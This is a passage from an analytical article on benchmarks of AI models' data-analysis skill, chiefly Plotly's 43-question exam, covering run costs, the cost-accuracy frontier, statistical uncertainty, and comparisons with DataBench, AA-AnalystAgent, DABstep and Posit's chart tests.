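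Particle-1 and GPT-6.1 Terra also found different needles, although each found three of the five. Plotly notes that Particle-1 found the pattern behind some component failures and GPT-6.1 Terra did not, so GPT-6.1 Terra must have found at least one that Particle-1 missed, in the alarm logs or the wind farm data. A user who gave both models the same data would have had at least four of the five patterns, but would have had to decide which model to believe when they disagreed.

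It is not clear why Particle-1 improved. Particle AI trained it on software and data engineering tasks with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well. The aim was for the model to use fewer tokens, and Particle AI reports that it writes 28% to 52% fewer than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on four coding and data engineering benchmarks, with about the same accuracy. Plotly points out that this training did not target judgment on analysis questions.

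The savings disappeared on Plotly's exam, where Particle-1 wrote about 11% more tokens per question than its base model and made about three more calls. Each extra call is another chance to break down a total or look at another chart, which helps with traps and needles. This would explain the gain, but Plotly hasn't published the number of calls for each kind of question, so nobody outside the company can check whether Particle-1 did the extra work on the kinds of question where it gained passes.

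The other possible explanation is chance, since Plotly ran each model only once. The base model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed only seven questions, and six of them were traps or needles, so any gain, real or lucky, had to come almost entirely from those two kinds. This weakens Plotly's argument that the direction of the change is consistent because the gains came on the kinds of question where the base model had scored lowest.

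## What a run of the exam costs

The cost of a run depends on how many tokens the model uses and what its provider charges for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 30 of the 43 questions in a run that cost $47.43. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, passed at least 36 for about 13 cents.

### How tokens add up to a bill

Providers charge for the fresh and cached text that a model reads (input) and for the text it writes (output), which has the highest price per token. Plotly reports the prices and token counts needed to calculate the cost of Particle-1's run.

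| Particle-1 | Tokens per run | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 3.27 million | $0.05 | $0.16 |
| Cached input | 13.07 million | $0.003 | $0.04 |
| Output | 0.30 million | $0.50 | $0.15 |
| Total | 16.64 million | | $0.35 |

Output made up less than 2% of the tokens but 42% of the cost. If the provider had charged full price for rereading cached input, the run would have cost $0.97. DeepSeek (2026) says charges for cached input often account for a large share of an agent's costs. For Particle-1, they were only 11% of the cost, because a cached token cost 6% as much as an uncached one.

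Each call resends the conversation, so the total number of tokens grows faster than the number of calls. Fireworks AI's *Introducing Ember-1* (2026) describes the growth as roughly quadratic. If the first call contains 20,000 tokens and each later call contains 4,000 more than the one before, ten calls use 380,000 input tokens in total, which happens to be Particle-1's average per question. Twenty calls would use 1.16 million, about three times as many.

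### Cost and score among the older models

The table gives Plotly's costs for the 22 older models at OpenRouter's prices on November 13, 2026, not the models' launch prices.

| Older model | Cost of a run | Score out of 43 | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $47.43 | 30 | 27 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $46.61 | 28 | 103 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $16.53 | 33 | 22 seconds |
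| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.76 | 35 | 32 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $9.58 | 30 | 24 seconds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $6.67 | 6 | 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | $6.30 | 30 | 40 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | $5.93 | 37 | 39 seconds |
| GPT-4o | $5.83 | 20 | 7 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.12 | 39 | 19 seconds |
| GPT-5 | $4.67 | 35 | 82 seconds |
| o3 | $4.30 | 32 | 20 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 | $4.13 | 27 | 13 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 | $3.02 | 34 | 13 seconds |
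| Kimi K2.5 | $2.32 | 32 | 112 seconds |
| GLM 4.6 | $1.84 | 31 | 84 seconds |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | $1.65 | 10 | 73 seconds |
| GPT-5.1 | $1.28 | 27 | 11 seconds |
| DeepSeek V3 0324 | $1.13 | 21 | 35 seconds |
| DeepSeek V3 | $0.94 | 17 | 27 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | $0.82 | 24 | 8 seconds |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $0.25 | 4 | 10 seconds |

The most expensive models did not score the highest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each cost about ten times as much as GPT-5 but passed five and seven fewer questions, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score of the 22 models and cost less than GPT-4o, which passed about half as many questions.

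Llama 3.3 70B is the oddest case, with a bill of $6.67 for six passes. Its median question took only five seconds, so a few very long conversations, which would hardly change the median, probably account for most of the cost.

### The cost-accuracy frontier

A model is on the cost-accuracy frontier if no other tested model scored at least as high and cost less. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, is off the frontier because GPT-5 also passed 35 questions and cost less than a third as much.

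If the 22 older models were the only ones, eight would be on the frontier. From cheapest to most expensive, they are Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5.1, GLM 4.6, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two newer models are enough to displace all eight. GPT-6 Luna outscores GPT-5, and Plotly puts the cost of its run at about 1/36 of GPT-5's, less than even Llama 4 Maverick's. Particle-1 passed 40 questions, one more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its run cost $0.35, about a fifteenth as much.

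On October 31, 2026, Plotly's leaderboard had 36 models, and its frontier included GPT-6 Luna, Particle-1 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in order of rising cost and score. Plotly places Particle-1 directly between the other two. Any model that had passed 41 or 42 questions by then must therefore have cost at least as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, which passed all 43.

Another 13 models had joined the leaderboard by November 13. One of them, Inkling 2 Small, passed 39 questions for $1.81. It is not on the frontier, because Particle-1 passed one more for about a fifth of the cost. But Particle-1 is closed, so an organization that has to run a model on its own machines can't use it. The $1.81 is only a rough guide for such an organization, which would pay for hardware and electricity instead. Gemini 4 Hydrogen joined on November 13 with a perfect score and would replace GPT-6.1 Sol on the frontier if its run cost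 less.

A change in price can also move a model on or off the frontier. On October 29, the day after Particle-1's release, MapleHill Labs' *Particle-1 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) used OpenRouter data to list the model at $0.25 per million fresh input tokens, $0.03 for cached input and $1.00 for output. Two days later, Plotly reported the much lower OpenRouter prices in the first table. At the earlier prices, the same run would have cost about $1.51, more than the $1.31 that GPT-6.1 Terra cost for the same score, so Particle-1 would not have been on the frontier.

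The thirty-sixth is also specific to this exam. Adamczewski found in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of a given level of performance has fallen faster for some kinds of work than for others.

### What a perfect score costs

GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both had perfect scores on October 31. Sol was the cheaper of the two, since only Sol was on the frontier of score against cost. Its run cost more than Particle-1's, which cost $0.35.

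The last column of the table gives a rough cost for the other three models with perfect scores, calculated by applying each model's list prices to the number of tokens Particle-1 used. Google's prices come from MapleHill Labs' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen API Pricing & Speed* (2026), Anthropic's from Artificial Analysis, and OpenAI's from the news site OODA Loop.

| Model | Fresh input, per million | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | Cost of Particle-1's tokens |
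|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle-1 | $0.05 | $0.003 | $0.50 | $0.35 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $0.075 | $7.50 | $8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $0.40 | $20 | $24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.16 | $40 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 | $61 |

These figures leave out the extra 25% that OpenAI charges for storing text in the cache.

The table includes GPT-5.6 Sol as a check because the actual cost of its run is known. The run cost $5.12, about a fifth of the $24 estimate in the last column, so the model must have used far fewer tokens than Particle-1. The other estimates could be too high for the same reason.

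A better estimate for GPT-6 Astra starts from GPT-5.6 Sol's actual bill. GPT-6 Astra's prices are 2.5 times as high, so its run would have cost $12.80 if it used the same number of tokens, but it may well have used fewer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, on a set of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra used a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens and cost about 15% more per task. If the same cost difference held for Plotly's exam, the run would have cost about $5.90, still about 17 times as much as Particle-1's for three more passes.

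The other two models tend to use a lot of tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 used 275 million on the tests behind Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with 73 million for the median model. At its maximum setting, it cost $26.54 per Index task. Plotly's entire exam cost less than that for 20 of the 22 older models. But the Index tasks took Fable 44 minutes on average, so they are probably much longer than an exam question. Gemini 4 Hydrogen has the lowest prices of the three, but LeMagIT's *IA : Gemini 4 Hydrogen pèche (lui aussi) par gourmandise* (2026) criticizes it for using too many tokens and blames its long written reasoning.

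### A year of questions

Plotly also converts the cost of a run into a yearly cost per person, assuming each person asks 10 questions a day on 250 working days. A run with GPT-6.1 Terra costs $1.31, or about three cents for each of the 43 questions. At 2,500 questions a year, that comes to about $76 per person.

Plotly gives yearly figures for GPT-6.1 Terra, Particle-1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The same arithmetic gives the others in this table.

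| Model | Score out of 43 | Cost of a run | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 to 39 | About $0.13 | About $8 |
| Particle-1 | 40 | $0.35 | $21 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at September prices | 36 | $0.46 | $27 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 40 | $1.31 | $76 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 39 | $1.81 | $105 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | $5.12 | $298 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | $47.43 | $2,758 |

For an organization with 1,000 users, choosing Particle-1 over GPT-6.1 Terra would save about $55,000 a year. The estimate assumes that users' questions take as many tokens as the exam's. A user who mostly looks up sales figures would probably cost less, and one who has a model search maintenance logs all day could cost much more.

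The savings are small compared with the value of people's time. For an employee paid $40 an hour, three cents is less than three seconds of work. GPT-6.1 Terra takes a median of 15 seconds per question, so the time an employee spends waiting for an answer costs the company about 17 cents, more than five times what the model costs. One wrong answer that takes an hour to sort out would cancel the savings from about 1,800 questions.

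By the same reasoning, speed can matter more than token prices. GPT-5 took a median of 82 seconds per question, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 and passed four more questions. If an employee's time costs $40 an hour, that difference is worth 70 cents a question, while the models' costs differ by about one cent. This only applies if the employee has nothing else to do while waiting. Llama 3.3 70B answers in five seconds, but it is too inaccurate for that speed to be worth much.

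### Price and efficiency

Particle-1's run cost 11 cents less than that of its base model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, because the price per token was lower. Particle-1 used more tokens, reading about 36% more per question and writing slightly more.

The difference arose because Plotly ran the base model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in September, when the run cost $0.46. By October 31 the model's price had fallen almost to Particle-1's, and the same run would have cost about $0.24. Particle-1's run cost about 11 cents more than that because it used more tokens. At the October prices, a customer would have paid about 46% more for Particle-1 and, on Plotly's results, received four more correct answers.

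The cost of a run can also depend on the time of day. When DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash in September, its own service charged twice as much at peak hours as at other times, according to Franzen.

### Fine-tuned models as cheap competitors

Particle-1 was the cheapest model on the October 31 leaderboard to pass 40 or more questions. It was also by far the cheapest to pass all five statistics traps, apart from a free preview of another model. Particle AI did this without paying to train a large model from scratch, because DeepSeek had already trained one and published the weights.

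Fireworks AI took the same approach with Ember-1, starting from Moonshot's Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked that model second to Claude Fable 5 on a benchmark of office work, but found that it cost more than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. Fireworks AI says reasoning sometimes makes up more than 90% of Kimi K3's output. Customers could lower the model's reasoning effort, but the company found that this reduced quality too much.

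Fireworks AI therefore trained the model to reason more briefly, running more than 50 training experiments and over 200 evaluations. Fireworks AI reports that Ember-1 matches Kimi K3's quality with 40% fewer tokens. On Plotly's exam, Ember-1 passed 39 questions, compared with 35 for Kimi K3.

Both companies wanted their models to use fewer tokens, and both new models did better at data analysis than the originals. Training a model to avoid unnecessary work may also help it stay on track through a long analysis. However, Particle-1 used no fewer tokens on this exam, and chance could account for much of both models' improvement.

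The evidence that fine-tuning makes models accurate at low cost also comes mostly from Particle-1. Ember-1 was not on the October 31 frontier, so at least one other model matched or beat its score for less money. Particle-1 is inexpensive to run largely because of its price per token, which Particle AI could change at any time.

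## How much a score out of 43 can show

Each score on Plotly's leaderboard comes from one attempt at each question. This is enough to show that models released in fall 2026 did much better than earlier ones, but not to date the first A to a particular month or to show that a model with a perfect score rarely makes mistakes.

### The same model on another day

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model can analyze the same table differently from one run to the next. Cui and Alexander (2026) measured this variation by testing six models with two wordings of the instructions and four temperatures (the temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is), ten times per combination. Across the 480 attempts, the results varied considerably even when the model, task, data and settings were the same. Cui and Alexander advise anyone who uses a model for data analysis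 to run it several times and look at the whole range of results.

Plotly has seen similar variation on its exam. It calls one run per model "a single sample" and reports that scores moved by up to three points, or three questions, when it repeated the exam with other models. A drop of that size would take a model from 41, an A, to 38, a B. Plotly does not say which models it retested or how often, and more repeats might show larger differences.

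### How firm is the July date?

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the first A in July 2026 with 39 passes, two more than GPT-5.2 had managed in December 2025.

Luck could easily produce such a gap. Suppose GPT-5.2 has a 37 in 43 chance, or 86%, of passing each question. It would then pass 39 or more, enough for an A, in about 26% of runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol's chance on each question is 39 in 43, it would miss an A in about 37% of runs. So if Plotly ran both models again, there would be only about an even chance that GPT-5.6 Sol would get an A and GPT-5.2 would not.

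Plotly's claim is more secure about the season, summer 2026, than about the particular model. Two other models from that summer passed 38 questions, and by the same arithmetic there is only about a 12% chance that all three would miss an A on a second run. The larger risk to the claim is that an earlier model was good enough for an A but was unlucky. Plotly could check this with ten more runs each of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which would cost about $110 at the prices it lists and would usually be enough to tell a real difference of two questions from luck.

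The surge in A grades in fall 2026 is much harder to explain by luck. Of the 34 models from that season, 20 earned an A (59%), compared with one of the 37 earlier models (3%). If the release date made no difference, about 10 of the 21 A grades would have gone to fall models. On another run, some of the 20 would get a B, but some of the ten fall models with a B would get an A.

### What a perfect run implies

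The next table uses the same simple model, in which every question is equally hard and the outcomes are independent.

| True pass rate | Chance of an A (39 or more) | Chance of passing all 43 |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 57% | 1% |
| 95% | 94% | 11% |
| 97% | 99% | 27% |
| 99% | Over 99% | 65% |

The last column is the pass rate raised to the 43rd power. A model that is right 97% of the time makes more than one mistake per run on average, but it passes all 43 questions in about 27% of runs. At 95%, it does so in about 11%.

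Lucky perfect scores become more likely as more models take the exam. If ten of the 20 models with an A were right 95% of the time, about one of them would get a perfect score by luck. At 97%, two or three would. So some of the four models with perfect scores might miss a question or two on a second run.

The calculation also works in reverse, giving the lowest true pass rate at which a perfect run is still plausible. The usual cutoff is a 2.5% chance, and a rate of about 92% multiplied by itself 43 times gives 2.5%. That rate is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for a model that passed all 43 questions.

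A model with a true pass rate of 92% gets about one answer in 12 wrong. Someone who asks it 2,500 questions a year, all as hard as the exam's, would get about 200 wrong answers. A model with a true rate of 99.9% would give two or three, but both models could get a perfect score on the exam. A model would have to pass a 367-question exam without a mistake to raise the lower end of the interval to 99%.

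### Unequal questions and shared mistakes

Real questions are not equally hard. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes a test of spreadsheet and document analysis on which each model attempts each question five times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right in 64% of its attempts. If every question had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 11% of them on all five attempts and nearly all of them at least once. It actually solved 41% on all five attempts, 40% on some, and 19% on none.

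Plotly's exam probably has a similar split, since OpenAI's later models pass the same 30 questions and differ only on the other 13. This doesn't change the estimates above much. If GPT-5.2 is certain to pass the 30 and has the same chance on each of the 13, its chance of an A falls from 26% to 20%. For a model with an average pass rate of 97% whose mistakes all fall on the five hidden needles, the chance of a perfect run falls from 27% to 22%.

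Mistakes that fall in the same run have the opposite effect. A model might pass everything in three runs out of four and miss five questions in the fourth, perhaps because its host was overloaded. Its average would still be about 97%, but 75% of its runs would be perfect.

More seriously, questions of the same kind may all test one habit. Every trap like the one with the support tickets tests whether a model breaks totals down by group, so a model that always does this will pass them all and one that never does will fail them all. Five such questions provide little more evidence than one. If so, the exam contains fewer than 43 independent pieces of evidence, and the true interval for a perfect score extends below 92%.

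### Other explanations for the trend

Even if luck cannot explain the surge, the cause might be that Plotly tested more models in fall 2026, rather than that the models were better. It names only four or five models for most earlier seasons, and the best of 34 will tend to score higher than the best of four. The number tested matters for the perfect scores but hardly at all for the A grades. If Plotly had picked four of the 34 fall models at random, there is a 98% chance that at least one would have had an A, but only a 41% chance that at least one would have had a perfect score.

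The harness could also favor newer models. Plotly has not described how it built the harness, but it began testing new models in September 2026, so it probably wrote and adjusted the instructions and tools while watching how the models of that time behaved. The choice of harness can change a model's score a lot. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports two independent results for one DeepSeek model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The evaluation firm Vals AI measured 54.68% with its own harness, and Artificial Analysis measured 78.7% with another. That difference of 24 percentage points would equal about ten questions on Plotly's exam.

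An unsuitable harness may well explain some of the worst early scores, such as Llama 4 Maverick's four passes, but it is a poor explanation for the later results. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed all 20 analytics questions, which required handling the tools competently. They lost their points on questions of judgment, where the fall models improved.

The effect of model settings on the scores is harder to rule out. Many recent models let the customer choose how much they reason before answering, but Plotly does not report the level it used for each model, the temperature, or any limit on answer length. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists its standard temperatures (0 for models that don't reason and 0.6 for those that do), output limits, the number of repeats for each test, and how often it retries a failed call.

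The times suggest that the models' reasoning settings differed. If Plotly left each model at its default, GPT-5.1 may have been set to reason very little, which would explain why it answered so much faster than GPT-5 and passed eight fewer questions. This is a guess, because times also depend on the speed of the provider's hardware. Time also predicts accuracy poorly across the whole list. Kimi K2.5 took 112 seconds per question and passed 32, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 seconds and passed 39.

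More reasoning does not always help, either. On the current leaderboard of the spreadsheet test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62.5% at each of its two highest reasoning levels and 61.3% at the next one down. Other settings may matter less than chance variation. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes running OpenAI's gpt-oss on a science test with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. If unreported settings affected Plotly's results, they most likely made individual older models look worse than they were, and so exaggerated the dips between seasons. They could account for the whole surge only if Plotly had run nearly every older model at too low a reasoning level.

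Eight of the 22 older models have open weights, so any company can host them. Some companies do this better than others, which adds another uncertainty to the models' scores. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a comparison of companies that host gpt-oss-120b. The model's scores on a mathematics competition differed surprisingly between hosts, even though each score was the average of 32 runs. Plotly does not say which companies hosted the models it tested through OpenRouter.

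If the questions leaked into training data, only newer models would benefit, which could produce the trend that Plotly reports. Leakage is unlikely to explain the first perfect score, because GPT-6 Astra came out in the month that Plotly began testing new models. That left almost no time for the questions to reach OpenAI's training data, unless Plotly had been trying them out on models for some months before. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen followed about two months later, so leakage is possible for them. But the companies would have received the questions without the answers, so their models would still have had to find the patterns. Plotly could test for leakage by planting new patterns in the same data and checking whether the four models still find them.

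The four perfect scores are evidence that the grader rarely rejects correct answers. If it rejected 2% of them, even a flawless model would pass all 43 questions in only 42% of runs, and four perfect scores would be surprising. The scores are not evidence against the grader accepting wrong answers, since that would make perfect scores easier to get. Newer models may also write more convincing explanations, and a lenient grader would then reward them for style.

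A grader can be checked against human experts, as *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) shows. In that test, models answer questions about scientific images and another language model grades the answers. Human experts graded 4,685 of the same answers and agreed with the grader on 99.9% of them. At that rate, about one run in 23 of an exam as long as Plotly's would contain a grading error. Plotly's answers are harder to grade, though, because an explanation of why some wind farms underperform can be partly right, while the answers in *VIALS* are short and the grader compares them with a reference answer.

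Together, these problems could shift individual scores by several questions, especially for older and weaker models. None of the problems comes close to explaining why 20 of the 34 fall models earned an A.

### A ceiling with four models on it

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced three tests in its Intelligence Index for this reason. Plotly's exam is saturated for the best models, although it still distinguishes the rest.

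Even the gap between the four models with perfect scores and those just below them is uncertain. GPT-6.1 Terra passed 40 questions, but its true pass rate could be as high as that of a model that passed all 43. Plotly can still compare the four on cost and speed, but the exam can't measure further progress, because a model twice as reliable as GPT-6 Astra would get the same score.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. Both tests are much harder than Plotly's exam, so its perfect score on 43 data questions is no great surprise. Broader tests do not always separate the best models by much either. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) places GPT-6.1 Sol one point below GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $0.72 per task, and GPT-6 Astra costs $3.26.

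Models can saturate a test without mastering the skill behind it. Couch and Altman wrote in June 2026 that their test of surprising plots was nearly saturated, but that agents still did not reliably take surprising evidence into account in real analyses. They called the test contrived, because the model has only one tool, which draws the plot, and little else to do. Plotly's hidden needles are closer to real work, since the model has to decide what to look at. But a model that knows it is looking for something odd has an advantage over an analyst who opens a table for another reason.

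### Plotly's interest in the result

Plotly already uses test results to persuade customers that AI can analyze their data. On the page for its older benchmark, Plotly writes that its success rate means "you can trust Plotly Studio to handle heavy lifting", although that benchmark only checks whether applications run. Plotly turned Studio into an analysis agent in May 2026, so a finding that models became good at data analysis only that summer is also convenient for the company.

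Other parts of the study are less convenient for Plotly. Najam advertised a 100% success rate for Studio in November 2025, and Plotly has since reported that no model it tested from that fall passed more than 31 of the 43 questions. Plotly also describes the mistakes of a model it praises, warns that a single run is a small sample, and notes that Particle-1's base model had become cheaper to run than Particle-1 itself. It publishes results for many competing labs, and nothing suggests that it favors any of them.

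Plotly's interest is therefore unlikely to have distorted the order of the models. It could more easily have affected the difficulty of the questions, the strictness of the grading and the choice of headline, which outsiders can't check. A company that wanted to announce that models are now good at data analysis could write an exam that the best models can pass, without falsifying any scores.

### Exams that repeat every question

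VIALS shows the value of repeating a test. Lau and colleagues ran each model three times on each of 161 tasks, such as reading a gel blot or counting cells in a microscope image. They published a confidence interval with each score, calculated from the differences between runs. The two best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, averaged 26.5% but got fewer than 17% of the tasks right all three times. A user who saw only the average would overestimate how often the models can be relied on.

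Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, in which models can use code and tools to inspect the images. Its main score measures consistency, counting a task only if the model gets it right in all three runs. In *VIALS-AA* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved around three-quarters of the tasks at least once, so they would look about equal if one correct run were enough. When all three runs had to be correct, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

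On the same test, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59% and GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher, though they tied at 43 on Plotly's exam. Four points is only about six tasks, so the order could still change, and reading scientific images is a different skill from analyzing tables. But both models scored well below 100%, so the test can show a difference between them.

Plotly could adopt this design cheaply. One run of all 22 older models costs about $192 at Plotly's listed prices, so two more runs of each would cost about $384 plus grading. Plotly could then report how many of the 43 questions each model passed every time. Models that now share a perfect score might get different results, and a perfect score on all three runs would be much stronger evidence that a model is reliable on those questions.

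The claim would still cover only those questions. The programmer Luu makes this point in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* about DeepSWE, a coding benchmark that runs each of its 113 tasks four times. GPT-5.5 scored 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54%, and GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks and worse on 22. This clear lead did not match Luu's experience of using the two models. He looked for tasks that resembled his own work and found about one. The problem is worse for a company that wants to know whether a model can analyze its data, because the company cannot read Plotly's 43 questions.

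## What other data analysis benchmarks find

Models also improved a great deal in 2026 on other makers' data analysis benchmarks, but none of the best scores in this section is perfect. Some of these benchmarks give the model a whole company's records. Others require it to answer the same question correctly several times, or hide an oddity in a chart it wasn't asked to check.

### DataBench and a company with messy records

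Hex's *Introducing DataBench* presents a benchmark of 100 tasks, released in August 2026. All the tasks concern Shorelane Commerce, a fictional office supplies business with six years of data in dozens of tables. In the history Hex invented for it, the company lost customer IDs when it changed platforms, never finished merging its data with that of a competitor it bought, and renamed a sales channel without updating the old records.

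Even a simple question about order volume and booked value then requires at least four decisions that the user doesn't mention. The model has to choose between two timestamps, combine the renamed channel's old and new names, keep canceled orders because the company counts them by convention, and work out which of five possible revenue columns the finance department means. Plotly's exam has ambiguous questions and faulty data too, but on DataBench one question can combine several such problems.

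GPT-5.6 Sol grades each answer three times against a written brief that gives the right answer, the evidence for it and the likely mistakes, and the majority verdict counts. The three verdicts agreed 96% of the time, which shows the grader is consistent but not that it is right. GPT-5.6 Sol also took the test, so it graded its own work. Still, Hex regraded every attempt by hand after some surprising results, and has explained its grading in far more detail than Plotly has.

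Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first when Hex set it to reason at high effort. Claude Fable 5 scored 85 out of 100, and none of the 32 combinations of model and effort level scored below 50. On average, models passed 75% of the direct questions and 66% of the open-ended tasks, which ask for a recommendation or a finished product. They passed 54% of the ten traps.

In one trap, two billing systems have conflicting records of which customers owe money, and the user wants a list of people to call. A separate cash ledger shows that most of the customers with conflicting records have already paid, so the obvious list, which includes all of them, is wrong. Only Opus 5 passed.

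Opus 5 got worse at the two effort levels above high. In one task, a customer paid $92,000 for a year and canceled four days later. At medium effort, Opus 5 correctly answered that the customer keeps access until the paid year ends. At maximum effort, it did three times the work and confirmed that the billing system had never cut a paid period short in 916 cancellations, but it still offered the cancellation date as a possible end to the customer's access.

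Hex sells the software the models worked in, so, like Plotly, it benefits if customers believe models are good at analysis. Hex still warns readers in its article to be careful about handing complex decisions to agents.

### Real questions from ClickHouse's employees

The database company ClickHouse built a benchmark from questions that its employees had asked an internal analytics agent. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) reports how 28 models, all run with the same harness, did on 201 of these questions. ClickHouse replaced the real names and figures and rebuilt the database with artificial records, but it kept the structure of 18 tables and 865 columns, and a model has to find the right tables itself.

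Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score, 76.6%, on September 1, 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has open weights, scored two percentage points lower and cost less than a quarter as much.

The real questions came without verified answers, so ClickHouse had three models solve each one and kept the questions on which at least two agreed. All three agreed on 51.7% of the final set, so the official answers to about 97 questions are based on a two-to-one majority. Claude Fable 5.1 was marked wrong on 47 questions, but it may have been right on some of them if the two models that agreed were both wrong. But ClickHouse also dropped 39 questions because all three models gave different answers, and those were probably among the hardest.

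### AA-AnalystAgent and the value of repetition

Artificial Analysis launched AA-AnalystAgent, its test of spreadsheet and document analysis, on August 10, 2026. The 80 questions cover 14 fields, from weather data to company valuation, and use real documents. Two sample questions draw on official reports of California's Medicaid spending, one set from 1997 to 2001 and another from 2024. The model has to identify which source and exceptions apply before calculating.

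Each question has a reference answer. A program first checks whether the numbers match, and a language model then judges the answer. Artificial Analysis publishes both grading prompts but keeps the questions private.

The main score counts a question only if the model answers it correctly on all five attempts. Claude Opus 5 led in August with 54%, and GPT-6.2 Astra led by early December with 62.5%, according to Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard. The top score rose from 43 questions to 50.

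The average attempt is a fairer comparison with Plotly's exam, because Plotly asks each question only once. On that measure, the best score rose from GPT-5.5's 66% in August to Inkling 2 Small's 71.3%. That Inkling model passed 91% of Plotly's questions.

The Inkling results also help explain why small models come so close to the largest ones on Plotly's exam. AA-AnalystAgent has many hard questions, but Inkling 2 Mini averaged 71.0% and solved 91.3% of the questions at least once, more than any other model. So a small model can do most of this kind of work. GPT-6.2 Astra's advantage is that it answers correctly more consistently. A company that used Inkling 2 Mini would save money on the model and spend some of the savings on checking its answers.

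### DABstep, with two very different top scores

The payments company Adyen and Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets, published the benchmark *DABstep* in 2025. Its more than 450 tasks come from a financial analytics platform and require a model to combine data with written documentation (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025).

The data includes 138,236 transactions, a table of fee rules and a manual of about 22,000 characters, according to *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026). An agent that looks only at the tables can write good code and still get a wrong number, because the rule it needs is in the manual. Each question has one correct answer, and a program accepts only a near-exact match. This avoids doubts about using language models as graders, but it rules out questions that call for a recommendation.

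The benchmark has 72 easy tasks and 378 hard ones. In 2025, the strongest agent in the original paper solved 76.39% of the easy tasks and 14.55% of the hard ones. Since then, most credible entries under known names have solved 20% to 26% of the hard tasks, with one from Google at the top of that range. *Fail Loudly* (2026) reports similar or worse results for two existing data analysis agents, which solved 20.1% and 1.1%.

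Yet Hex writes that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, can reach 89% on DABstep. If that is an overall score, the model must have solved at least 87% of the hard tasks.

Leaked answers cannot explain the difference, because *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* recovered answers to only 59 of the hard tasks, or 16%, from public sources. A more likely explanation is that the tasks resemble each other. Adyen and Hugging Face produced the 450 tasks by changing the merchants, months and thresholds in a smaller set of questions, and 294 of the 332 hard tasks that the paper examined concern fees. A developer who works out the fee rules once and gives the agent a correct function for them could solve a large share of the benchmark with almost any model. This explanation is a guess, because Hex does not describe the agent behind the 89%.

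Adyen and Hugging Face have stopped validating new entries on the official *DABStep Leaderboard* because they plan to release a second version. Developers can still submit results to a separate list, but a new record there would not be officially checked. DABstep is therefore a poor guide to how fast models have improved, since its highest scores may depend mostly on the software around the model.

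### Two chart tests from Posit

By June 2026, models had nearly saturated bluffbench, Posit's first chart test, which uses surprising plots. *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch, 2025) gives an example with a well-known dataset about cars. More powerful cars normally travel fewer miles per gallon. Posit secretly changed the data so that the chart no longer showed this, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still described the usual decline.

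The test has three conditions. The hardest uses secretly altered versions of famous datasets, as in the car example. The middle one uses new data whose column names suggest a false pattern. For example, the names suggest that exam scores rise steadily with hours of study, but in the data the scores jump at 20 hours. The easiest uses neutral names. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got their single-digit scores in the hardest condition. They scored 50% to 65% in the middle one and 67% to 85% in the easiest.

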